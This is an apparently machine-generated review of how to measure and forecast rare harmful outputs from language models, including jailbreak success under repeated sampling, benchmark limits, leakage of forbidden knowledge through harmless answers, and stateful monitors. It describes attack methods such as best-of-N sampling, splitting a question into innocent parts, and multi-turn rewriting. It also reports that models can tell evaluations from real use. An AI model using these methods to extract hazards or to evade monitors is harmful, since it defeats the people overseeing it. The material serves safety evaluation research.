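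Real models fall between the two extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts by language models at 128 mathematics problems and repeated attacks on several companies' models with 159 harmful prompts. On any single problem or prompt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts followed 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, so the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially. The average across all problems or prompts approached complete success much more slowly, usually as a power of *k*, because a small fraction had a tiny *p* and attempts on them kept failing long after the rest had succeeded. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attacks succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no resistant prompts to slow the average.

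A developer who can afford 100 tries per query but wants to know what 1,000 would do has to estimate how uneven the rates are. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model them with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *α* and *β*. Under this model, the share of queries still unbroken after *N* tries shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup> when *N* is large. If *S<sub>n</sub>* is the share that the attacker has already broken after *n* tries, the forecast for *N* tries is

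$$S_N \approx 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If half the queries break within 100 tries and *α* is 0.3, about 75% should break within 1,000. This share rises faster when *α* is larger, although one passage of the paper has this backwards.

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta method on 12 combinations of attack, target model and automated judge. When they used 100 tries per query to forecast the share of queries that would succeed within 1,000, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. The error was 12.04 points for the simpler method of putting each query's observed rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The simpler method underestimates because it assigns a rate of zero to any query with no successes in 100 tries, and so predicts that the query will never succeed. In one combination, it predicted that 77% of queries would succeed at least once, the Beta method predicted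 89%, and the actual figure was 93%. Rankings based on single tries were also unreliable, since an attack that was weaker on the first try had overtaken a stronger one by the fifteenth. The fitted *α* applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of queries that produced it.

### What a test with no failures shows

A query that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 3%. This follows from the "rule of three", which statisticians use when a test has found no cases of what it was looking for. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a single failure of the safeguard is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that to 5% and solving gives

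$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that answers none of them harmfully has a harm rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but a service that received 100,000 similar requests could produce about 570 harmful answers and still be consistent with the test result.

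For the aggregate risk over *N* events to be at most 1%, the rate per event has to be at most 0.01/*N*. By the rule of three, showing this requires 300*N* trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of events in the deployment. No developer can run that many trials for a popular product, so the case for its safety against rare harms has to rest on something besides failure-free tests.

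Kaur still sees value in benchmarks, because many harms are not that rare. The paper compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is some value with the hypothesis that it is half that value. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of about 14, which is substantial evidence. For 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 passes all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and reducing its chance of a clean run to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 300,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit and calculates that, for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even a clean run of that size would not double the odds of the safer hypothesis. For such harms, the paper's advice is to "stop asking for larger benchmarks" and rely on other kinds of evidence.

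These calculations assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among the results, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153. The measured rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, after sampling five responses per prompt. The share of responses that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

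Kaur counts a whole campaign by a skilled red-teamer as one trial, even if it contains a hundred probes, because each probe depends on the last. A single trial can still provide strong evidence. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of nine toward the model being acceptable. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take roughly 4,400 fixed prompts to provide the same evidence. If the campaign would also break the acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are illustrative. To measure the 90% figure, a laboratory would have to run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that almost none publish such a result.

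### Forecasting failures that testing has not seen

A test can yield more information if it records each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 still has an elicitation probability of 0.001. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these probabilities to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

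They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries of a deployment. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is given by the formula at the start of this section, with one sampled answer per query. Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low, as with 100,000 queries that each have a 0.00001 chance of a harmful answer.

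All three depend on the few most dangerous queries. Let *Q<sub>p</sub>*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of *Q<sub>p</sub>*(1,000), but *Q<sub>p</sub>*(100,000) requires extrapolation. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution. In that tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *ψ* falls along a straight line:

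$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope *a* is negative, and the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. By definition, a share 1/*n* of queries score above *Q<sub>ψ</sub>*(*n*), so log(1/*n*) = *aQ<sub>ψ</sub>*(*n*) + *b*. Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, rearranging gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

The paper prints log *n* − *b* in the first of these, which is a sign slip.

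An invented example shows how much the sign matters. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−6</sup>. The line through those two points has *a* = −8.0 and *b* = −27.9. It predicts that one query in 10,000 will reach 10<sup>−4.5</sup> and one in 100,000 will reach 10<sup>−3.4</sup> (about 1 in 2,400). Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters. With the sign as printed, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be 99%.

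For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A helpful-only Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers discarded any that already contained the key part of the answer. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions. In most experiments the "behaviour" was one fixed harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives its exact probability. This takes little compute, but it ignores every other wording that would be just as useful to an attacker.

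The table compares the method's average errors, in powers of ten, with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail error | Bell-curve error | Typical Gumbel-tail miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 | about 50-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 | about 6-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 | about 20-fold |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better than the alternative, but a 20-fold error is large for a safety decision. An aggregate risk forecast at 1% might really be 0.05% or 20%. Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method is often fairly accurate but sometimes too far off to be useful. The average error fell by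 about 0.7 powers of ten when the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

Underestimating risk is the dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the bell-curve method 72% of the time.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a key term. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. This overstates the method's accuracy, because probabilities large enough to show up in a few hundred samples leave less room for error. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether worst-query risk would exceed 50%. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions such as seeking power. Those tests varied the developer's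 instructions to the model and involved no attacker.

### Measuring small probabilities, and how wording changes them

Measuring the elicitation probabilities of full answers is the resource-intensive part of this approach, and Angell and colleagues show why a few samples are not enough. They gave 313 harmful queries to five small open-weight models, without trying to get around refusals. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%.

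Their method for reducing the cost is importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening an internal signal associated with refusal, and then collect answers from the copy, where harmful ones are common. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth. For *k* answers *x<sub>i</sub>* from the copy, the estimate is

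$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where *h* is 1 if an automated judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every answer that the original can. A copy that differs too much from the original gives erratic weights, so the researchers blend the two models, or switch back to the original partway through an answer, and search for the settings with the least noise.

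The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for Phi-4, were not checked this way. By the rule of three, 10,000 brute-force samples without a harmful answer show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

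Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 queries. The paraphrases kept the meaning and were not attempts to defeat the safeguards, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A typical paraphrase would change the probability less, but the worst one can account for most of the total risk. If users chose among the 25 paraphrases equally often, that one alone would bring the average rate to at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the original rate. A benchmark with only one version of each question could miss nearly all of the risk.

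### Do test queries resemble real ones?

Jones et al. and Angell et al. both assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the way they split their data made this true in their experiments. Jones et al. divided one pool of generated queries into test and deployment sets, and they say they did not study shifts between the two. Angell et al. randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to the test set and 70% to the deployment set. With 25 paraphrases per question, almost every question in the deployment set also had a version in the test set. Their forecasts of worst-case risk were accurate, but the experiment shows only that the method can extrapolate to more queries of the same kind.

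Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the Gumbel-tail forecast on real user prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. The behaviour they measured was mild: starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

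Their explanation is that a test set can lack a rare kind of input even if it comes from the right distribution. They built a case in which a model has to protect a password and 0.32% of the prompts are unusually strong attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the worst deployment score lies far above it. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also show that fitting a line to ten points tends to give forecasts that are too high when the tail is straight. That may be why fewer than half of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were underestimates, since one model generated all their queries for each substance from a single instruction. The 34% figure is therefore not a reliable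 estimate of the method's error rate on real traffic.

To reduce the forecast's error, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until the forecast fits it, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. This requires training data that includes the rare inputs, so it can't help with a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

A tail probability depends on both the model and the set of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make this explicit by generating prompts from a fixed mathematical recipe. They estimate the probability of rare events in stages, for example the chance that a prompt passes one level of severity and then the chance that such a prompt passes the next. Four stages with a 10% chance each give 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations they could estimate how often a model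 produces extremely long answers, but the estimates varied substantially with the recipe, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. They also describe a trade-off in which red-teaming finds more failures than sampling ordinary prompts does but, unlike sampling, doesn't show how common those failures are.

Public benchmarks look different from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A clean benchmark result doesn't put an upper limit on harm in deployment unless a further argument connects the two sets. However, most of the real queries were ordinary, and benchmark prompts might be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

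The best evidence for the assumption comes from OpenAI, which can use its own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took users' conversations with an older ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. It then compared the predicted rates with the actual rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Among behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual ones.

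The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated software environment differed from the real one. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the real rate was 35.2. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of using older conversations, the largest error was about 2.5-fold. For ordinary chat with successive versions of one product, last year's queries therefore seem to be a good guide to this year's. But the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, and these forecasts left out business accounts, software access and coding agents. In a separate experiment on coding agents, which used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own employees, simulated misbehaviour rates for an existing model were similar to its real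 ones.

Williams and colleagues also found that models can distinguish the usual tests from real use. A GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better on inputs it classifies as tests, the test will underestimate the elicitation probabilities in deployment, and making the test larger won't correct this.

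Rare harms are still the hardest to catch, even with realistic queries. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does for answers. Oversampling would still miss failures that depend on new tools or features, because the old conversations contain no requests that use them.

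## Can answers that are harmless one by one add up to a hazard?

Harmless answers can add up to a hazard that a count of harmful outputs will miss. Suppose a model has access to a secret number between 1 and 1,024, and a filter blocks any answer that states it. The model will still answer yes-or-no questions. "Is it above 512?" rules out half the candidates whether the answer is yes or no, and each well-chosen question after that halves the rest. After ten answers, only one candidate remains. The filter has blocked none of these answers, and a reviewer who read each one separately would pass them too.

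The natural unit here is the bit, the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely candidates. The secret number holds log<sub>2</sub>(1,024) = 10 bits, and each halving question reveals one. A question like "Is it 700?" reveals much less, about 0.011 bits on average, because the answer will almost certainly be no. The number of answers is therefore a poor measure of how much someone has learned. Repeating a question yields nothing new, so adding up separate leaks can overstate the total.

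Adding up the information each answer reveals on its own can also understate the total, which never happens when probabilities of harm are added. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 1,024, and the model gives out two numbers in that range. The first is random, and the second is the secret plus the first, starting again from 1 after 1,024. Either number alone reveals nothing about the secret, but subtracting the first from the second reveals all ten bits.

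Real cases fit this pattern. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several questions beforehand, but did not directly ask how to build a bomb. It is unclear how much the answers helped him.

### Measuring forbidden knowledge

The idea of accounting for this kind of leakage in language models comes from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They argue that safety tests usually check whether a model produced a forbidden output, but a person with a harmful aim only needs the knowledge. They use the term "inferential adversary" for someone who infers that knowledge from permitted outputs. Such a person can succeed to varying degrees, whereas an attempt to force a forbidden output either succeeds or fails.

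They therefore measure how far a conversation moves a person's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If the person gives that answer a probability of *p*<sub>0</sub> before the conversation and *p*<sub>1</sub> afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is

$$IIL = p_1 \log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and the secret number scores ten. Multiplying by *p*<sub>1</sub> gives more weight to people who end up confident in the right answer. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores 2.85 bits and the second 0.03 bits, because the second still leaves the person with almost no confidence in the right answer. A fact the person already knew scores zero.

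Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter had classed as unsafe. They used two small models to try to extract the answers from a larger model protected by filters. In all four comparisons, the small models gained more information from permitted answers than from a standard method of forcing forbidden ones, and three of the differences were statistically significant. The question sets are small, but the result supports the claim that a filter can classify every answer correctly and still fail to keep hazardous knowledge from being extracted.

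### The guarantee over many interactions

Their proposed safety guarantee has two numbers, a leakage limit and a number of interactions *k*. To meet it, a provider has to keep the expected leakage within the limit for any *k* questions that someone might ask, and for every starting belief in a specified set. Checking every combination of questions is infeasible, so Glukhov and colleagues offer a composition rule, a theorem that bounds the total leakage of many interactions by the bounds on each. If no single answer leaks more than *b* bits on average, the total *L<sub>k</sub>* satisfies

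$$L_k \le kb + D$$

where *D* measures how strongly the answers depend on one another once the forbidden fact is held fixed. The example with the random number shows why *D* is needed. Each answer there leaks nothing, so *kb* is zero, and all ten bits come from *D*.

*D* is zero if every answer is a fixed function of one underlying truth, as with the halving questions. A language model's answers on a technical subject share a lot of material besides the forbidden fact, so *D* is probably not zero for them.

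The theorem also assumes a non-adaptive safeguard, which must judge each answer without access to the earlier ones. Glukhov and colleagues made this choice because a person can hold separate conversations, so a safeguard can't rely on having the history. Their definition also fixes the list of questions in advance, although a real questioner would usually read one answer before choosing the next question.

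The proof also seems to contain an error. The leakage measure covers only forbidden conclusions, but the last step treats it as covering all conclusions. Suppose the secret is a number between 1 and 100, the only forbidden conclusion is that it is 50, and the only permitted questions are "Is it 50 or less?" and "Is it 50 or more?" Each question leaks at most 0.01 bits on average and *D* is zero, so the theorem caps the pair at 0.02 bits. The pair actually leaks 0.066 bits, because two yeses prove that the number is 50. The bound holds for ordinary mutual information, which counts every conclusion, but Glukhov and colleagues avoided that measure because it would penalise a model for convincing someone of a harmless answer.

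One possible safeguard of this kind adapts randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys. It passes on the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns an empty one. Setting *t* to *b* divided by the leakage of the worst possible answer keeps the leakage from every interaction within *b*.

The safeguard makes the model far less useful. If the worst answer would leak 2 bits and the provider will accept 1 bit over 100 interactions, then *b* is 0.01 and *t* is 0.005, even with *D* at zero. The model would answer one question in 200, and the expected benefit to ordinary users would fall by the same factor wherever the provider applies the safeguard. Applying it only to suspicious questions would spare most people, but the questions that add up to a hazard don't look suspicious.

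### How privacy researchers keep accounts

Glukhov and colleagues modelled their approach on differential privacy, a mathematical framework for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The count alone doesn't identify anyone, but if it rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving prenatal care.

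Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, so that one person's data hardly affects the result. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take two databases, *D*<sub>0</sub> and *D*<sub>1</sub>, that differ in one person's row. An algorithm *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

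$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] + \delta$$

*ε* limits how much one row can change the probability of a result, and *δ* is a small allowance for rare failures. With *ε* at 0.1 and *δ* at zero, including a person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Now suppose that an analyst gets 100 answers, each with *ε* = 0.1. Simple composition adds the values and gives a total of 10. Advanced composition accepts a small extra allowance for failure, the slack *δ′*, and in return gives

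$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

With *k* = 100 and a slack of 0.00001, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, for a total of 5.85.

Together, the answers can multiply an observer's odds about one person by at most *e* raised to the total, apart from the rare failures that the slack covers. That factor is about 22,000 for a total of 10 and about 350 for a total of 5.85. Under the lower total, an observer who began with even odds on whether someone's record was in the database could end up 99.7% sure. The advanced rule is a large improvement, but it still doesn't give a strong guarantee for 100 answers that each look very private.

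The advanced total is lower because the losses from separate answers partly cancel. The privacy loss of an answer is the strength of the evidence it gives about the person. In this example it lies between −0.1 and +0.1, and it is negative when the noise misleads the observer. Simple composition counts every answer as a loss of +0.1. Steinke notes that the chance of the maximum loss on any one answer is at most about 52.5%, so with independent noise the chance of it occurring 100 times in a row is at most about 1 in 10<sup>28</sup>.

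The average loss is much smaller, at most *ε*²/2, or 0.005 per answer and 0.5 over 100 answers. Random variation around the average grows only with the square root of the number of answers, so a standard deviation of 0.1 for one answer becomes 1 for 100. Steinke's version of the rule allows for the average plus 4.8 standard deviations, which gives 5.30. The formula above gives 5.85 because it uses a looser estimate of the average. Murtagh and Vadhan also quote an exact formula for the lowest total that is valid for all algorithms with these settings, which is about 4.3 here.

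| Answers at *ε* = 0.1 | Simple composition | Advanced composition |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 |

Simple composition gives a lower total than advanced composition for fewer than 29 answers. Over thousands of answers, even the advanced total stops growing like a square root, because the average loss starts to dominate and grows in direct proportion to the number of answers.

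Privacy accounting handles a determined questioner better than the 2024 theorem does, because both composition rules remain valid when someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. But the rules require the number of answers and the value of *ε* in advance, which doesn't suit an open-ended conversation. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) addressed this with the odometer, a running bound on the loss, and the filter, which stops the answers before the loss exceeds a limit. In *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022), Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues built filters that match advanced composition even when the privacy settings change along the way.

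### Does the accounting work for hazardous knowledge?

Differential privacy protects a person's row in a dataset without anyone having to list the harmful inferences. Hazardous knowledge has no equivalent unit to protect, so a provider would have to specify in advance the forbidden questions, their answers, and what people might already know. The guarantee would not cover a dangerous method missing from the list, and a complete list would itself be hazardous.

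Later research has mostly applied this kind of accounting to problems where it is clearer what needs protection. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) limits what a model's output reveals about a defined secret, and counts a fixed amount of leakage for every token. The measured leakage was about 17% of the amount counted, so a fixed limit on total leakage would be reached roughly six times too early. Counting the actual leakage instead would need a new composition argument, and it might let an attacker influence the count. The guarantee also covers only inferences about the secret, not the reproduction of content, which matters if the content itself is dangerous.

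*Anchored Decoding* (2026) addresses copyright by setting an information budget for how far a model's output may diverge from that of a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text. This approach looks promising for hazardous knowledge, because a model trained without the dangerous material could replace the list of forbidden answers. But the budget applies to one response at a time, so it would still need a composition rule for a person who asks many questions.

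Two other papers study how much an attacker can learn from a series of queries. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) defines a game in which an adversary uses harmless outputs to infer a yes-or-no fact about confidential text a model is working with. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) gives the minimum number of queries for an error rate of *e* as log<sub>2</sub>(1/*e*) divided by the bits leaked per query. This can't be a universal minimum, since ten exact answers reveal the secret number above with no error. No later work appears to have turned the 2024 theorem into a working limit on hazardous knowledge.

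Another difficulty is deciding which answers to count together. Differential privacy adds up the privacy loss for a dataset, no matter who asks the questions. If an AI provider set a separate limit for each account, a person with five accounts would get five times the limit. With 100 answers per account at *ε* = 0.1, the simple total for that person would be 50 instead of 10. Several people could also pool their answers. A single limit shared by all users would solve both problems, but a popular service would reach it almost immediately.

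Heavy use is a problem even when each person honestly keeps to one account. The contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological classifiers averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. At 0.1 per exchange, the average contractor's total would be 266 under simple composition and about 53 under advanced composition, both too large to rule anything out.

The slack is also harder to accept for hazardous knowledge than for a health survey. A slack of 0.00001 means, roughly, that one person in 100,000 might learn more than the limit allows. That may be tolerable when the failure exposes one health record, but if the secret is how to make a weapon, a single failure could lead to serious harm.

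The most basic difference between the two problems may be what legitimate users want. A statistician wants averages and an intruder wants one person's row, so noise can frustrate the intruder while barely affecting the averages. But a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may want the same fact about a virus. Glukhov and colleagues prove a version of this point for every safeguard that meets their limit, not only randomised response. The further a legitimate user's interest lies outside the forbidden subject, the more they can learn from an answer, so the researchers whose work is closest to the hazard lose the most.

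The accounting is not routine even in its original field. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature and notes that the Census Bureau and large technology companies use it, but warns that a lack of standards can make it hard to use well.

### Detecting the pattern instead of limiting the leak

Given these problems, some researchers have turned from limiting leakage to detecting people who are assembling something harmful. The 2025 benchmark by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tests stateful defences, which keep a history of each user's queries and judge them together. It uses 50 biology questions that a weak model usually got wrong and safety-trained models refused. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly. The weak model got about 51% right when it could draw on GPT-5's answers to other questions. Guessing would get roughly a quarter right,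 so the gain is substantial but smaller than the two percentages suggest.

Measuring the gain this way doesn't require calculating bits, but it still requires a list of forbidden questions. The defences in the benchmark also rely on each user keeping a stable account, and the paper acknowledges that attackers may change accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts as it arrives. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews it as a whole. The researchers tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden among harmless conversations and compared it with a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time.

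| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Attacks caught by standard monitor | Attacks caught by grouping monitor |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 75% | 81–87% |
| 100 | 55% | 66% |

The two monitors wrongly refused similar shares of the harmless conversations, about 2–3% in the upper row and 1.5% in the lower. The grouping monitor also tended to catch attacks earlier, which matters because a permitted answer can't be taken back. Its advantage over a leakage limit is that most users notice no difference, with negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

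The monitor offers no guarantee, however, and at the higher ratio it missed a third of the attacks. A real service would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as that ratio grows. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would also wrongly refuse something in about 15,000 of them.

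## Does exposure change the system being tested?

Multiplying last month's failure rate by this month's traffic gives a sensible forecast of this month's failures only if the system has stayed the same. AI systems can change within a conversation, because earlier turns affect how they answer the next request. They can also change between sessions if they keep a memory, and they change between versions as developers retrain them on what testers find.

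The formula for aggregate risk can allow for this. Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that event *i* causes harm, given everything that happened before it and no harm so far. Then

$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - h_i)$$

This formula is exact however strongly the events depend on one another, even though it looks like the one for independent events. Finding *h<sub>i</sub>* is hard because a test on a fresh system measures only its starting value. Suppose each request's chance of causing harm rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% over 4,000 requests. A test of the fresh system would forecast an average of four harms, but the true average would be 12.

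### Within a conversation

In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) attacked nine models of up to 72 billion parameters with 989 requests for help with misconduct such as insider trading and money laundering. If a model gave no harmful instructions on the first try, an attacking model continued the conversation for up to five rounds in all, using feedback from three AI judges to rewrite its request. An answer counted as harmful if at least two judges rated it harmful.

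Success rates ranged from 53% to 92% on the first try and from 80% to 99.5% after five rounds. The first-try rates are no doubt high partly because each model had instructions to play a former black-hat trader who explains methods without moral judgment.

These rates are cumulative. Once a request has produced harmful instructions, it counts as broken in every later round, so the rate can't fall. Dividing each round's new failures by the number of requests still unbroken gives a rough estimate of *h<sub>i</sub>*. The table shows this estimate for the two models that resisted best on the first try, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and Qwen3-30B.

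| Round | Nemotron, broken so far | Nemotron, newly broken among the rest | Qwen3, broken so far | Qwen3, newly broken among the rest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 53.3% | 53% | 59.4% | 59% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 49% | 65.0% | 14% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 54% | 72.2% | 21% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 44% | 76.6% | 16% |
| 5 | 95.9% | 34% | 80.1% | 15% |

The chance of breaking a request that had not yet been broken did not climb steadily for either model. But the requests that remain are the harder ones, so a level rate could still mean the attacker was making progress on each one. Testing this would have required giving the attacker the same number of rewrites in fresh conversations, where the model has no history.

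They also report a severity measure, the Risk-Adjusted Harm Score, which runs from −0.6 (worst) to 0.5 (best). A harmful answer lowers the score more if the judges rate it severe and agree with one another, and slightly less if it carries a legal or ethical disclaimer. Refusals that offer a safe alternative raise the score. All nine models' scores fell over five rounds, with Nemotron's going from −0.211 on the first try to −0.266 after the fifth. Dimino and colleagues conclude that longer attacks make disclosures more severe as well as more frequent.

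The scores don't support the claim about severity. Each score is an average over all 989 requests, so it tends to fall when another request draws a harmful answer, even a mild one. Nemotron's first-try score works out at about −0.40 per harmful answer. A further 42.6% of the requests drew harmful answers in later rounds, but they lowered the average by only 0.055, or about 0.13 each. The later disclosures were therefore probably milder than the early ones. This comparison is rough, because the score also reflects safe alternatives and disagreement among judges, but all nine models show the same pattern.

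Commercial models also tend to fail more often in conversations than on single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, they used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations totaling 6,986 prompts, or about 4.8 per conversation. Extra attempts would raise the attack success rate even if the model never changed, so the table includes the rate that 4.8 independent attempts would produce.

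| Model | Single prompt | 4.8 independent attempts | Measured in conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 12.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 61.6% | 73.3% |
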